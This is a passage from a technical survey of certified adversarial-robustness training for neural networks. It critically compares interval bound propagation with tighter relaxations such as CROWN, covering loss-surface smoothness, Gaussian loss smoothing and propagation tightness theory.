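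The second theorem limits how much the gradient can change. Every relaxation that Lee and colleagues consider bounds a logit difference by a linear function of the input, g·x + b. IBP fits this description with g = 0, because it bounds each neuron by constants. The theorem makes two assumptions, both of a kind called Lipschitz: the gradient of b, and the class probabilities computed from the bounds, change at most in proportion to the change in the weights. If inputs have length at most R, the change in the loss gradient between weights θ₁ and θ₂ is then at most the average, over the data, of the largest value across classes of

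2ε‖∇g‖ + R‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖,

where K depends on the constants in the two assumptions. For IBP the first two terms vanish. Lee and colleagues conclude that g largely determines how smooth the loss is, and that IBP has a smoother loss because its g is zero.

The theorem does not prove this conclusion. K differs between relaxations, and IBP puts its whole bound into b, so its K could be large. A sum with fewer terms is not necessarily smaller, and an upper limit on the change does not determine its actual size. The measurements are better evidence that IBP is smoother.

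Jovanović and colleagues object that it is unclear how the theory extends to discontinuous relaxations. In the network with one neuron, CROWN's bound drops by 1 when w crosses 0, however small the step, so the probabilities computed from it also jump and the second assumption fails. The objection applies to CROWN-IBP (R), one of the methods Lee and colleagues set out to explain, but not to CAP, which is continuous. The first assumption is not strictly true even for IBP. If x lies in [−1, 1], IBP's upper bound on wx is |w|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0. Lee and colleagues describe their assumptions as natural for two sets of weights that are close together, such as those before and after a single step.

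### A method designed to be smooth and tight

Lee and colleagues then designed a relaxation to have both tight bounds and a favourable loss surface, starting from CROWN-IBP (R). For an unstable neuron with input v, any line av with slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and CROWN's rule sets a to either 0 or 1. When they set the slopes at random instead, the loss surface tended to be smoother when more of the slopes were 0. Setting every unstable slope to 0 gave a favourable surface, but the bounds were looser and the trained network was worse.

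Their method therefore chooses the slopes by their effect on the loss. It gives each unstable neuron a random slope between 0 and 1, moves the slope by at least 1 in whichever direction lowers the certified loss, and clips the result to that range. The slope always ends at 0 or 1, so the method picks from the same two lines as CROWN, but it picks slope 0 more often. The choice can still switch abruptly as the weights change, so the loss is not guaranteed to be continuous.

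The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Each network was certified with the same bound used to train it. The CIFAR-10 rows are for the smaller of two architectures.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 90.2 |
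| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 22.1 |

The new method was the best of the four in eight of Lee and colleagues' twelve settings and came close to the best in the others, which all had small radii. Its lead over IBP at large radii was often under two points. On the larger CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255, it reached 31.6%, below the 33.1% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for CROWN-IBP with a gradual switch to IBP. Lee and colleagues argue that this switch works because it brings in IBP's smoother loss.

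The results are consistent with both tightness and smoothness mattering, but they do not separate the two. On a network trained with the new method, the method's bounds were also tighter on average than those of CROWN-IBP (R), so either property could explain why it did better.

### Evidence from training and from modified relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues measured continuity and sensitivity while training the fully connected MNIST network. To find jumps, they computed the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction and looked for places where it changed between neighbouring points by more than about ten times as much as it did on either side. They repeated this for 100 inputs every 50 training steps. CROWN's loss jumped more often than CROWN-IBP (R)'s, and CROWN-IBP (R) also trained a better network.

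The sensitivity figures are less direct. The researchers counted the layers with at least one unstable neuron and put that number into the formula for the degree, instead of measuring how much the loss curved. A layer of 400 neurons therefore counts the same whether one neuron is unstable or all 400 are.

Networks trained with CROWN or hBox finished training with far fewer jumps than other networks, but still had poor certified accuracy at radius 0.3. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the jumps harmed training earlier, before the networks learned to avoid them. The result is also consistent with jumps doing little harm. In two small demonstrations, gradient descent struggles with a jump in CROWN's loss and with the sensitivity of DeepZ's loss. These only illustrate the problem, because the researchers chose the networks that showed it best from a random sample.

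Changing the relaxation itself gives a stronger test. If jumps and sensitivity cause the paradox, then removing them from a tight relaxation should make it train better than IBP. The modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried, none of which beat IBP, show how hard it is to improve one property without harming another:

- Fixing CROWN's lower line at 0 removes the jump at −l = u but creates a new one at l = 0, where the neuron becomes stable and the lower line changes from 0 to v. A looser lower bound for stable neurons removes that jump too. The result is continuous and still tighter than IBP, but the upper line contains λ, so it is as sensitive as before.
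- Replacing CROWN's upper line with v − l, and keeping 0 as the lower line, removes the sensitivity. The bounds become looser and still jump. A further change makes them continuous but costs most of the remaining tightness.
- hBox can bound an unstable neuron by v from below and v − l from above. This moves its jump to u = 0. Using the same loose bounds for neurons that are always off removes the jump, but the tightness score falls to 0.00, against 0.73 for IBP.

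No modification was continuous, insensitive and clearly tighter than IBP, so the experiments did not test the theory decisively. The modifications' failures are consistent with the theory but could also have another cause. Jovanović writes that a relaxation with all three properties may still exist, but considers changing the training procedure more promising.

*Certified Defenses*, an earlier version of Jovanović and colleagues' paper, came closer to the decisive test. It trained networks with the triangle and with a new relaxation, the parallelogram, with lower lines 0 and v and upper lines u and v − l. Both relaxations are continuous, and the paper argues that both should be less sensitive than DeepZ, because the parallelogram's lines all have slope 0 or 1 and the triangle has λ only in its upper line. Both reached a lower training loss than all five older relaxations.

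The experiment used a small network, with two layers of 20 hidden neurons, and 1,024 MNIST images compressed to 16 numbers each, yet training still took about 13 hours. It compared losses, each computed with the relaxation's own bounds. The triangle's loss would be lower even on identical weights because its bounds are tighter, so a lower loss need not mean a more robust network. The parallelogram's result is more informative, because the parallelogram was looser than DeepZ on a normally trained MNIST network, with a tightness score of 2.10 against DeepZ's 2.63.

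### How much a high degree explains

The true degree can be much lower than the upper limit given by the formula. For the network with two identical neurons, the formula gives a limit of 4 for DeepZ, but the actual bound, (w² − 1)/2, has degree 2 because both neurons share a denominator. For a large network, the formula gives the degree the bound would have if no such simplification occurred anywhere.

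The definition also changes only the first layer's weights, whereas training changes all of them. If every linear layer's weights shift in proportion to δ, each layer multiplies IBP's bounds by another factor containing δ, so the degree rises to the number of linear layers, which is still far below 60,000. But if only the last layer's weights change, the hidden neurons' bounds stay fixed and DeepZ's output bound is piecewise linear, like IBP's. The large degrees describe how the output bound responds to the early layers, and the derivation gives no figure for training as a whole.

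A high degree does not imply a difficult surface. The function δ + 10⁻⁹δ¹⁰⁰ has degree 100 but is almost a straight line for δ between −1 and 1, while 10⁶δ² has degree 2 and curves steeply. A function of low degree can also have bad minima. IBP's bound is made of straight pieces that meet wherever a neuron changes stability, and such a function can have any number of local minima. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* treats sensitivity as a proxy for the number of local minima, but the degree derivation does not establish that link.

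The degree alone is also a poor guide to how badly a relaxation trains. The fully connected MNIST network has five linear layers, the widest with 400 neurons, and the formula gives DeepZ a degree of more than a trillion. The convolutional network has three linear layers and a degree in the tens of millions. Yet at radius 0.3, DeepZ trailed IBP by 9.8 points on the fully connected network and by 17.0 on the convolutional one, the opposite of the order the degrees would predict. The networks differ in other ways too, so this does not refute the explanation.

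Counting each relaxation's defects does not predict the results any better. CROWN-IBP (R) is both discontinuous and sensitive, while DeepZ is only sensitive, yet CROWN-IBP (R) gave the better result on the convolutional network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that CROWN-IBP (R) has a lower degree. The difference is a factor of about three on a network of that depth, but there is no theory for how many points of accuracy a network should lose from a difference of that size.

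There is good evidence that IBP has an easier loss surface, since the measured jumps and gradient changes both favour it. It is less certain that the harder surface causes the worse results, because relaxations that differ in their surfaces also differ in their bounds. A more direct test is to keep the relaxation fixed and change only the surface, for example by using Gaussian smoothing to average the loss over small random changes to the weights.

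## Whether smoothing the loss surface lets tighter bounds win

If tight relaxations train badly because their loss surfaces are rough, smoothing those surfaces should let them overtake IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this with Gaussian smoothing in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. With smoothing, CROWN overtook IBP on small networks at small radii but not at large ones. On a larger network at a small radius, CROWN was ahead of IBP even without smoothing.

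### The smoothed loss

Let L(θ) be the certified loss at weights θ. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces it with

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e),

where e is random noise that adds to each weight an independent normal value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The earlier example with one neuron shows what this does to a jump. CROWN's lower bound there is 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0, so at w = 0.1 the ordinary slope leads away from the higher bound nearby. The slope of the smoothed bound is

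Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below the one given. The first term is the average of the ordinary slopes, and the second comes from the jump. At w = 0.1, the result depends on σ:

- With σ = 0.02, the slope is still 1.00, because the noise almost never reaches the jump.
- With σ = 0.1, the slope is −1.58, so training lowers w towards the higher bound nearby.
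- With σ = 1, the slope is 0.14, because such wide noise almost hides the jump.

Balauca and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable if the original loss grows more slowly than roughly exp(|θ|²). Certified losses meet this condition because they grow only polynomially with the weights. The slope of the smoothed loss is bounded if the weights stay within a bounded region. They also show that smoothing makes each local minimum less sharp. Sharpness here means the most that the loss varies within the surrounding region that contains no other minimum.

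The theorem does not guarantee that the smoothed loss is easy to optimize or that its lowest point is a good network. The limit on the slope can be very large. In the example, with σ = 0.001, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −398 at the jump. The proof about local minima covers only a single weight and assumes that σ is small enough to ignore the loss outside the surrounding region, but in practice the noise may have to reach past a bad minimum to remove it. In a one-weight illustration by Balauca and colleagues, σ = 0.25 left a bad minimum in place, σ = 0.5 removed it, and σ = 1 moved the global minimum far from its true position.

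They found the same pattern in a three-layer convolutional network. Along the direction of CROWN's gradient, a σ of 10⁻⁶ left a bad minimum, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat. Yet they started training with a larger σ, 10⁻³, and values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² worked best in a separate test. These findings are compatible because a loss that looks flat over a short distance can still slope over a longer one, but it remains unclear which features of the surface the smoothing removes during training.

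### Two ways to estimate the smoothed slope

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its slope from samples, using two algorithms.

Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) uses only values of the loss. It draws a random change e, computes the loss at θ + e and at θ − e, and repeats this for many changes. The estimated slope is proportional to the sum of

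e × [L(θ + e) − L(θ − e)].

On average, this gives the correct direction for the smoothed loss, even where the original loss jumps. In the example at w = 0.1, raising and lowering w by 0.05 gives bounds of 0.15 and 0.05, which favours raising w. Raising and lowering it by 0.15 gives bounds of 0.25 and 1, which favours lowering w much more strongly.

PGPE also adjusts σ as it trains, and it works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. But each pair of loss values tests only one direction. Balauca and colleagues used 256 loss values per step, enough to test 128 directions, to train networks with 5,200 to 6,800 weights.

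Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) adds random noise to the weights several times, computes the ordinary gradient each time, and averages the results. Balauca and colleagues used two samples, so each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. They set the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by hand and reduced it on a fixed schedule.

RGS is not guaranteed to recover the smoothed gradient where the loss jumps, because the gradients on either side contain no information about the jump. In the example with w = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the average gradient is 0.84, but the true slope of the smoothed bound is −1.58, so RGS would move w in the wrong direction. If a loss consists of a continuous part plus flat steps, RGS optimises only the continuous part. With many weights, such a split may not exist, and the result can depend on the path training takes.

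### Three-layer networks

Balauca and colleagues first trained the three-layer network with each relaxation, using either ordinary gradients or PGPE. They verified every network with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN-IBP (R), ordinary | CROWN-IBP (R), PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
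| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 70.55 | 71.95 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 35.75 | 37.51 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.66 | 21.40 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

In all four settings, IBP gives the best result with ordinary gradients and CROWN gives the best result with PGPE. At the two small radii, CROWN with PGPE also beats IBP with ordinary gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it leads by 1.26 points in certified accuracy and about six points in clean accuracy. At the two large radii, IBP with ordinary gradients beats every method trained with PGPE. At 8/255, CROWN does slightly worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients.

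The reversal under PGPE is weaker evidence than it looks, because IBP lost about three to four points in every setting. Balauca and colleagues started PGPE from adversarially trained networks because it is slow, but started ordinary training from random weights scaled to suit IBP. IBP bounds are usually very loose on adversarially trained networks, so this choice may have favoured CROWN.

Starting from an adversarially trained network may also account for much of the final accuracy. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and training with CROWN and PGPE raised it only to 94.19%. The main results don't include the starting networks' certified accuracy.

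RGS provides a cleaner test because it used the same kind of starting weights and the same schedule as ordinary training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN from 36.72% to 41.14%, well above the 37.69% for ordinary IBP. The drop for IBP on MNIST suggests that CROWN's gains don't come from noise in the weights improving training in general.

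These gains support the view that CROWN's loss surface is harder to optimise. They provide less evidence about continuity, since RGS does not account for the jumps themselves. CROWN's sensitivity is a more likely reason for the gains, though the noise could also help in a way unrelated to the loss surface.

Smoothing made the largest difference on an MNIST network with only 1,100 weights. At radius 0.1, ordinary training reached 82.46% with IBP but only 68.47% with CROWN. RGS raised CROWN to 82.66%, and PGPE raised it to 85.00%. Balauca and colleagues also used PGPE to train on α-CROWN, a tighter version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines for each input, and reached 85.15%. PGPE can therefore train on a relaxation that they treat as non-differentiable, but the gain of 0.15 points over CROWN, with no repeats over random seeds, is too small to show that the extra tightness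 helped.

### Five-layer networks

The next experiments used a five-layer convolutional network at small radii. They included MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the IBP loss and an adversarial loss. All figures are in percent.

| Training method | MNIST 0.1, certified | CIFAR-10 2/255, clean | CIFAR-10 2/255, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 95.82 | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| MTL-IBP | 96.25 | 67.03 | 53.81 |
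| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 95.95 | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| CROWN, RGS | 97.15 | 67.88 | 54.91 |

CROWN with RGS is the best of the four on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, most of its lead comes from CROWN itself, which beats IBP by 7.80 points with ordinary gradients, while RGS smoothing adds only 1.75. On MNIST, CROWN and IBP are almost level with ordinary gradients, and nearly all of the final lead comes from RGS.

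The paradox therefore disappears on this network at 2/255 without any change to the loss surface. On the three-layer network at the same radius, IBP was about one point ahead. The trend is similar on MNIST at radius 0.1, where CROWN trails IBP by 14.0 points on the network with 1,100 weights and by 1.2 on the usual three-layer network, but leads by 0.1 on the five-layer one.

Balauca and colleagues expect tight bounds to matter more in deeper networks, because errors in the bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Their results fit this expectation but do not isolate the effect of depth, since the five-layer CIFAR-10 network also has about 40 times as many weights as the three-layer one.

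The training recipe also matters. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes an automated search over the hyperparameters of several methods, with 300 trials per method in each setting. The search showed that older comparisons had tuned IBP poorly and that IBP benefits from more training on the ordinary loss. Better tuning of IBP might therefore narrow CROWN's lead of 7.80 points.

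The same search gives independent evidence that the best choice of bound depends on the radius. It covered CROWN-IBP, which mixes the CROWN-IBP (R) bound with the IBP bound, on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. The best settings ended training with a high weight on the tighter bound at 2/255 and a weight close to zero at 8/255. The search used no smoothing, so tighter bounds can help at small radii even on the original loss surface.

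Balauca and colleagues also trained a wider five-layer network with 1.25 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34% and MTL-IBP 56.36%. They did not report CROWN with ordinary gradients on this network, so the contribution of smoothing is unknown. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, CROWN with RGS reached 19.73% and MTL-IBP 18.07% with a five-layer network at radius 1/255.

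Neither result is the best known for its dataset. MTL-IBP reaches 63.24% on CIFAR-10 and 27.73% on Tiny ImageNet with a seven-layer network of about 17 million weights. Balauca and colleagues could not train that network with CROWN because CROWN's bounds take too much computation. So far, training larger networks with looser bounds that are faster to compute has given better results than training smaller networks with tighter bounds.

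### Large radii

At large radii, CROWN with RGS still scored below IBP. On the five-layer network, it reached 87.04% on MNIST at radius 0.3, against 87.71% for IBP, and 25.25% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, against 29.12% for IBP.

The weak PGPE results could come from having too few samples. In the separate MNIST test, increasing the number of loss values per step from 64 to 1,024 raised the gain over the starting network from 0.05 to 0.48 points, but took more than 13 times as much computing. Balauca and colleagues also trained PGPE on short schedules with little tuning. These problems do not explain why RGS fell behind on the five-layer network, because RGS estimates the gradient in every direction and followed the normal schedule.

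Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii need stronger regularisation than CROWN provides. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, which makes the network harder to certify, and IBP training counteracts this by restricting the network more severely. To see whether tight bounds could still help, they continued training IBP-trained networks on CROWN bounds with RGS. Certified accuracy rose from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST and from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10.

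Both networks did much better than those trained with CROWN and RGS from the start, which fits the idea that IBP provides something CROWN lacks. But the gains over IBP alone are small, and there was no control in which IBP training continued for the same extra time.

Difficulty of certification cannot be the whole explanation either. On CIFAR-10, the network trained from the beginning with CROWN and RGS withstood attack on 25.93% of test images, and the verifier certified 25.25%, which is nearly all the robustness the network could have had. This network was less robust than the one trained with IBP, so any missing regularisation must affect robustness itself and not just how easily a verifier can prove it.

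Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox may have causes other than discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity. Their results suggest that a rough loss surface explains part of CROWN's disadvantage on small networks, but they do not show that it explains IBP's advantage at large radii, where the paradox is strongest.

### The cost of training on CROWN bounds

Testing the explanation on larger networks takes a lot of computation because CROWN repeats its backward pass for every hidden layer. With m fully connected layers of n neurons each, this takes about m²/2 matrix multiplications of about n³ operations each. *Certified but Private* (2026) therefore gives CROWN's running time as O(m²n³). IBP multiplies a vector by a matrix at each layer, so its running time grows only as mn². The structure of convolutional layers can reduce both running times.

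Balauca and colleagues measured the time needed to train the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. IBP took one hour on one graphics processor (GPU), while CROWN with RGS took about 350 GPU-hours, or 2.2 for each of 160 passes through the data. RGS accounts for only a factor of two of this slowdown. Zhang and colleagues likewise noted that linear relaxations can slow training by a factor of hundreds. PGPE would have been slower still, at an estimated 48 GPU-hours per pass.

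Better software could reduce the computation required. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) presents Scepter, a system that works out in advance which neurons each bound depends on, then generates a program it can reuse whenever the weights change but the architecture does not. Scepter computed CROWN bounds 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA, an existing library for such bounds, and handled a network with 13.6 million neurons.

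The same idea might work for training, which changes the weights at every step but keeps the architecture fixed. But Singh and colleagues tested it only for certification, and training also needs the gradients of the bounds. Even with a sixfold speedup, CROWN would still be far slower than IBP.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, train on tight bounds in a different way, using zonotopes, the sets DeepZ uses. Most certified training uses a relaxation only to find the worst-case loss and then follows a single gradient. Koller and colleagues give each possible output in the zonotope its own gradient, which points partly towards the centre of the set, so training shrinks the set as well as moving it towards the right answer. They report performance competitive with other robust training methods, and aim for networks that a fast verifier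 can check without splitting the problem.

Engineers have also begun to train on CROWN bounds outside image classification. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes networks that help plan the operation of power grids. Their training loss includes CROWN bounds on the worst violation of the grid's limits, and training skips slope optimisation to save time.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies similar bounds to controllers for robots and other machines. If the bound over a region of inputs stays too loose to prove the required property, training splits the region into smaller boxes and continues on those. On images, tight relaxations have done best when the boxes are small. For a quadrotor drone, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The comparison did not include a controller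 trained with IBP, so it does not show whether the tighter bounds caused the speedup.

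## How interval training makes loose bounds tight

IBP's bounds are very loose on networks trained in the ordinary way, but IBP training can change the weights until the bounds are almost exact. Mao and colleagues built on this idea to explain how training can succeed with a bound that starts out so loose. Arguments about the loss surface address a different question, as they try to explain why tight relaxations train badly.

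A network with one input x and no ReLUs shows how the weights affect the tightness of IBP's bounds. Two hidden neurons compute px and qx, with p and q nonnegative, and the output is px − qx. If x can vary by ε in either direction, the output can vary by |p − q|ε. IBP bounds the two neurons separately and gives (p + q)ε. With p = 3 and q = 1, the output can vary by 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε. With p = 2 and q = 0, the network computes the same function, 2x, and IBP is exact.

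Suppose that x is positive and that a positive output is the correct answer. IBP's lower bound on the output is

(p − q)x − (p + q)ε.

The ordinary loss depends only on the first term, so it is the same for both settings. The IBP loss also depends on the second term, which training can shrink by lowering p and q together.

### Propagation tightness

Most of the theory concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. If the weight matrices are W₁ to W_L and ε is the list of input radii, the output radii are

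true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε and IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

The two boxes have the same centre, and their radii differ only in when absolute values are taken. For the true radius, we multiply the weight matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of every weight before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. The propagation tightness τ of an output is its true radius divided by its IBP radius. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when IBP is exact.

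For example, let W₁ and W₂ both be [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are their sum, 2x₁, and their difference, 2x₂. The product W₂W₁ is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], so the true radius of each output is 2ε. The product |W₂||W₁| is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], so the IBP radius is 4ε. Both outputs therefore have τ = 1/2. For the first output, the IBP radius is twice the true radius because IBP adds the sizes of the two contributions of x₂, although they cancel.

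Rescaling the weights changes the width of the IBP box but not τ. Multiplying W₁ by 10 makes both radii ten times larger, so τ stays at 1/2. Dividing every weight by 10 makes the IBP box a hundred times narrower but no more accurate. Some initialisation schemes keep the width of the box constant from layer to layer, which does not affect τ.

### When IBP is exact

A network is propagation invariant if τ = 1 on every input box. Mao and colleagues give an exact condition for linear networks with two layers. The path from input j to output i through hidden neuron k contributes the product of its two weights, W₂[i,k] × W₁[k,j]. The true radius depends on the absolute value of the sum of these products, and the IBP radius depends on the sum of their absolute values. The two radii are equal only if all the non-zero products for a given input and output have the same sign. In the example, the paths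 from x₂ to the first output contribute +1 and −1, which violates the condition.

Networks with no negative weights always satisfy this condition. Other networks can satisfy it too, but if no weight is zero, they have little freedom in their signs. Take any two inputs j and j′ and any two outputs i and i′. If IBP is exact, each of the four entries of W₂W₁ that connect them has the same sign as every path product behind it. For a hidden neuron k, the four path products multiply to

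(W₂[i,k] × W₂[i′,k] × W₁[k,j] × W₁[k,j′])²,

which is positive. The four entries must therefore also multiply to a positive number, so the signs of any three determine the fourth. In a d × d matrix, choosing the signs of one row and one column fixes all the others. That leaves 2d − 1 free signs out of d², or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

This restricts a classifier, because any two outputs must respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input. Any three classes include a pair for which no pixel raises one score and lowers the other, so the network can tell those two classes apart only by how strongly their scores respond.

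The restriction disappears if weights can be zero. When W₁ is the identity matrix, each input has its own hidden neuron, so only one path connects it to each output. IBP is then exact for any W₂, even [[1, 1], [1, −1]], whose four entries multiply to −1. A linear network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as its input can therefore compute any linear function with exact IBP bounds. For linear networks, exactness is the strong form of regularisation that Mao and colleagues describe only when the weights are dense or the layers are narrow.

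### Random weights

Before training, τ is low. Mao and colleagues consider a linear network with two layers, n hidden neurons and independent, normally distributed weights with mean 0. The expected true radius divided by the expected IBP radius is

τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The true radius adds n path products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √n. IBP adds their absolute values, and that sum grows like n. At a width of 500, τ is about 0.056, which means that the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

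Depth makes this much worse, because each further pair of layers multiplies τ by another small factor. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, τ is at most τ(n) raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers of width 500, this upper bound is about 0.00018. The variance of the weights does not affect τ, so starting with smaller weights does not help.

ReLUs raise τ slightly. In a random network with two layers, about half of the hidden neurons are off for any given input, so the network behaves like a linear one of half the width. As the width grows, τ approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 times its value for a linear network of the same width. In simulations on MNIST, the ratio was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

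### The case for width

Mao and colleagues argue that trained networks need width, even though the results above might suggest that narrow networks suit IBP best. They support their argument with a theorem about compression.

Images have many pixels, but natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. As a simple model of this, suppose that all data points lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A linear network can project each point onto k hidden neurons and then map it back to d dimensions without any error. A box around a data point is harder to reproduce, because it extends beyond the subspace in every direction. If the subspace has a random orientation, the expected IBP radius after reconstruction is

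(1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd)) × k × ε,

or about 0.64kε when d is large. For fixed k and growing d, the expected true radius approaches a value that is close to 0.8√k ε for large k. With k = 100, the points come back unchanged, but the true box is about 8 times wider than the original and the IBP box about 64 times wider.

If the hidden layer has d neurons, the network can instead pass each coordinate through its own neuron, and both boxes keep their radius of ε. The extra width makes this possible, but training still has to find weights that suit IBP. For example, the same formula with k = d = 100 describes a network that rotates its input at random and then rotates it back. This network copies its input perfectly, but its expected IBP radius is again about 64ε.

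### The theorem about training

The central theorem concerns how IBP training changes τ. Write W\* for |W_L ⋯ W₁|, W† for |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, and R(ε) for the average cross-entropy loss computed from the IBP box. R(0) is then the ordinary loss, and R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss that comes from the box. The theorem states that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where both gradients are taken over all the weights and ⟨ , ⟩ is their inner product. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. To first order, the part of the step that comes from the extra loss therefore never lowers τ.

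In the 2026 revision of the paper, Mao and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The network is linear, and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- W\* and W† are differentiable, and every entry of W† is positive.
- Tightness is homogeneous. This means that W\* = τW† with a single positive τ for all entries, that this continues to hold as the weights change slightly, and that τ is differentiable.
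- The weights affect the true radii relatively less than the IBP radii. For every entry, ‖∇W\*ᵢⱼ‖/W\*ᵢⱼ ≤ c‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ, with the same c between 0 and 1 (but not equal to 1).
- The constant c satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of W\*. It is enough that c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M).

The proof uses the fact that τ is the ratio W\*/W†, so it can rise because the true radii grow or because the IBP radii shrink. Under the fourth assumption, the shrinking of the IBP radii dominates in the direction that raises τ fastest. A small step in that direction therefore narrows the IBP box, which lowers the extra loss. The step also changes the outputs at the original input, which could raise the extra loss again, but the limits on M and on the inputs keep this change small enough that the extra loss still falls.

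These assumptions are demanding. The example with [[1, 1], [1, −1]] is not homogeneous, because W\*/W† is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, even though both outputs have τ = 1/2. The fourth assumption fails for every two-layer linear network, because the gradients of W\*ᵢⱼ and W†ᵢⱼ contain the same weights up to sign and so have the same length. The assumption then requires W†ᵢⱼ ≤ cW\*ᵢⱼ, which is impossible because c is below 1 and W†ᵢⱼ is never smaller than W\*ᵢⱼ. The theorem can therefore apply only to networks with at least three layers.

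The conclusion can still hold when the theorem's assumptions fail. The theorem does not cover the network that computes px − qx, because it has two layers, but lowering p and q together still reduces the IBP loss and raises τ.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives only the direction in which the extra loss pushes τ in a single step. The full step also follows the gradient of the ordinary loss R(0), and that part may lower τ by more than the extra loss raises it. The theorem does not show that τ rises over a whole training run, or how high it would go.

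### What changed in the 2026 revision

When Mao and colleagues published the theorem at ICLR 2024, they fixed c at 1/2 and set no limit on M or the inputs. Their proof treated the slope of the loss with respect to the box's radius as a constant, but this slope depends on the weights. The revised proof accounts for that dependence, so it needs the extra assumptions.

The new limits are much stricter for networks with large logits. M is the largest absolute value that any logit can reach when all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The old value c = 1/2 is now allowed only if M is at most 1/3, and a two-class network with logits that small has an ordinary loss of at least about 0.41. If M is 5, c can be at most about 0.08.

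The revision also tightens several other results:

- The theorem about signs now says explicitly that the weights involved must be non-zero at every hidden neuron. The identity matrix shows why this matters.
- The result about depth now refers to the ratio of expected radii. The published version called this the expected tightness, which is a different quantity in general.
- The factor of √2 for ReLU networks is now a limit for large widths. The published proof treated a neuron's being on or off as independent of its weights. The new one uses a weaker fact: reversing the signs of all weights into a neuron switches it on or off but leaves their absolute values unchanged.
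- The compression theorem now gives the exact constant for IBP and states which quantities are fixed when the limit is taken.

Mao and colleagues have formalised all the revised theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that trained networks satisfy those assumptions.

### Measuring τ in ReLU networks

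Different neurons are active for different inputs in a ReLU network, so it has no single τ. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local τ at each input. They remove the neurons that are off at that input, which leaves a linear network, and compute its τ with all input radii equal. The result is exact for boxes small enough that no neuron is unstable.

The local τ can understate how loose the bounds are on larger boxes. In the network for |x|, only the first neuron is on at x = 0.5, so there is just one path and the local τ is 1. On the box [−1, 2], however, the true output range has width 2 and the IBP range has width 3, so τ is 2/3.

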